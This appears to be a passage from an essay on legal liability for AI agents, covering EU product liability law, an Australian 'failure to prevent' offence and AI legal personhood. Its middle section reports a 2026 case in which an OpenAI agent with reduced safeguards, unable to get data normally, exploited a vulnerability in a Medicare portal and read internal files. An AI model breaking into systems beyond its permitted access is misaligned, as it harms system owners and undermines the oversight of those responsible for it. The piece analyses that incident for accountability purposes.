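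The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, counts software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for the harm that defects cause, whether or not they were at fault. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If several businesses are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim all of it from any of them. A manufacturer also cannot reduce what it owes the victim by showing that a third party's act contributed. It has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states can restrict this. The developer in variant C might try to use that defence, but research on emergent misalignment makes it harder every year to argue that the defect could not have been discovered.

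The debtor could not use the directive to recover the $40,000, however, because it covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. The debtor would have to sue under ordinary national law, for instance for fraud or negligence.

### Who answered for the Medicare breach

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes it as an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*, the agent was researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in parts of Victoria. When it could not get the figures normally,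 it found a vulnerability in the portal and read internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

Nobody had asked the agent to break in, so the case is more like variants B and C than variant A. Whether it is closer to B or C depends on what OpenAI should have expected from a model with internet access and reduced safeguards.

Australian politicians described the agent as the one that acted. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", and that his deputy, Richard Marles, said it had chosen to "scale the fence". But Albanese complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that "our models took actions we did not intend". This also describes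 the models as acting, but it does not blame them or deny that OpenAI had to answer for them.

OpenAI would also be solely to blame for reporting the breach late, even if the agent were fully responsible for the breach itself. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but the company did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff there noticed the email a day later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports Albanese's criticism of OpenAI's delay.

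The company apologised in late September and promised an Australian task force to prevent future attacks (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026). In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney that the breach should not have happened and that the company should have done better (Infobae, *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA*, 2026). He also said that OpenAI now monitored its models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected use of the internet. OpenAI gave an account of what had happened and said what it would do differently, which is close to what Kiener thinks the lorry driver owes the child's parents.

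Nobody faced punishment. Marles said the breach raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law, and several experts wanted prosecutors to charge the company. But the federal police told a parliamentary inquiry they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports this and adds that OpenAI is not expected to face consequences. Albanese called the direct effects minor, which may help explain why.

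In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* describes plans for a regulator and mandatory reporting, which had been voluntary. The government also agreed to consider a new "failure to prevent" offence. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a company would commit this offence if it was responsible for developing a model that did harm and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent that harm.

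Such an offence would cover the developer in variant B, whom the ordinary law of accomplices and instruments does not cover. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the company intended a threat or that the agent was capable of a guilty mind. The offence would also avoid Kaiserman's complaint about convicting people of other people's crimes, because the company would be guilty of its own omission. The careful developer in variant C would be innocent because it would have taken reasonable steps. The main difficulty is deciding what steps are reasonable when researchers' understanding of how training goes wrong changes from year to year.

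### Making the system a legal person

The Australian government would have had trouble suing the agent, which had no money and no address. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue that societies could change this where it would be useful, without first deciding whether AI systems are conscious. They regard personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that communities give to things for practical reasons. For example, New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 without claiming that it was conscious. The bundle can vary, so an AI system could be subject to sanctions without having the right to vote.

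Their model for accountability is the arrest of ships. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner is in another country or hidden behind shell companies, so maritime law lets a claimant sue the ship itself. If the owner does not come to court and pay, the authorities can seize and sell the ship.

Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there may be nobody else to sue. A court could seize the agent's operating funds or "arrest" its software. For this to work, the agent would need a stable identity, perhaps through registration with an authority or a cryptographic address.

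This argument works well for agents without owners, and it doesn't require anyone to think the ship or the agent is blameworthy. But the debt-collection agent has a developer that is easy to find and can pay. Arresting a ship also pressures its owner, because the owner wants that particular ship back. A developer can start another copy of its agent in minutes, so a court would have to stop every copy to put the same pressure on the developer.

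The main objection to legal personhood for AI systems is that it would let developers escape liability. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that people could use artificial legal persons as liability shields. Suppose the debt-collection company registers its agent as a person, gives it $1,000 and has it deal with debtors in the agent's own name. The debtor wins a judgment for $40,000 against the agent and collects only the $1,000. If the law treats the agent as a separate business, like a subsidiary, the developer may owe nothing.

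Defenders of personhood can reply that the agent should be liable alongside its developer, not instead of it. Whether that protects victims depends on the rule for sharing losses. Under joint and several liability, adding a defendant never reduces what the debtor can recover. If each defendant pays only its own share, the debtor loses the share of any defendant that has no money. If a jury put 30 per cent of the fault on a penniless agent, the debtor would lose $12,000 of the $40,000. In California the debtor could still recover the full $40,000, because it is an economic loss, but could lose 30 per cent of any compensation for fear.

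Personhood might also weaken AB 316. Defendants in California can still point to the comparative fault of other persons and entities, and an agent with legal personhood might count as one. The developer could then use the agent's decision to reduce the damages, though not as a complete defence. A legislature that wanted to make AI agents liable without shielding their developers would have to close this loophole, keep developers liable for the whole loss, and require each agent to carry insurance, with the developer presumably paying the premiums.
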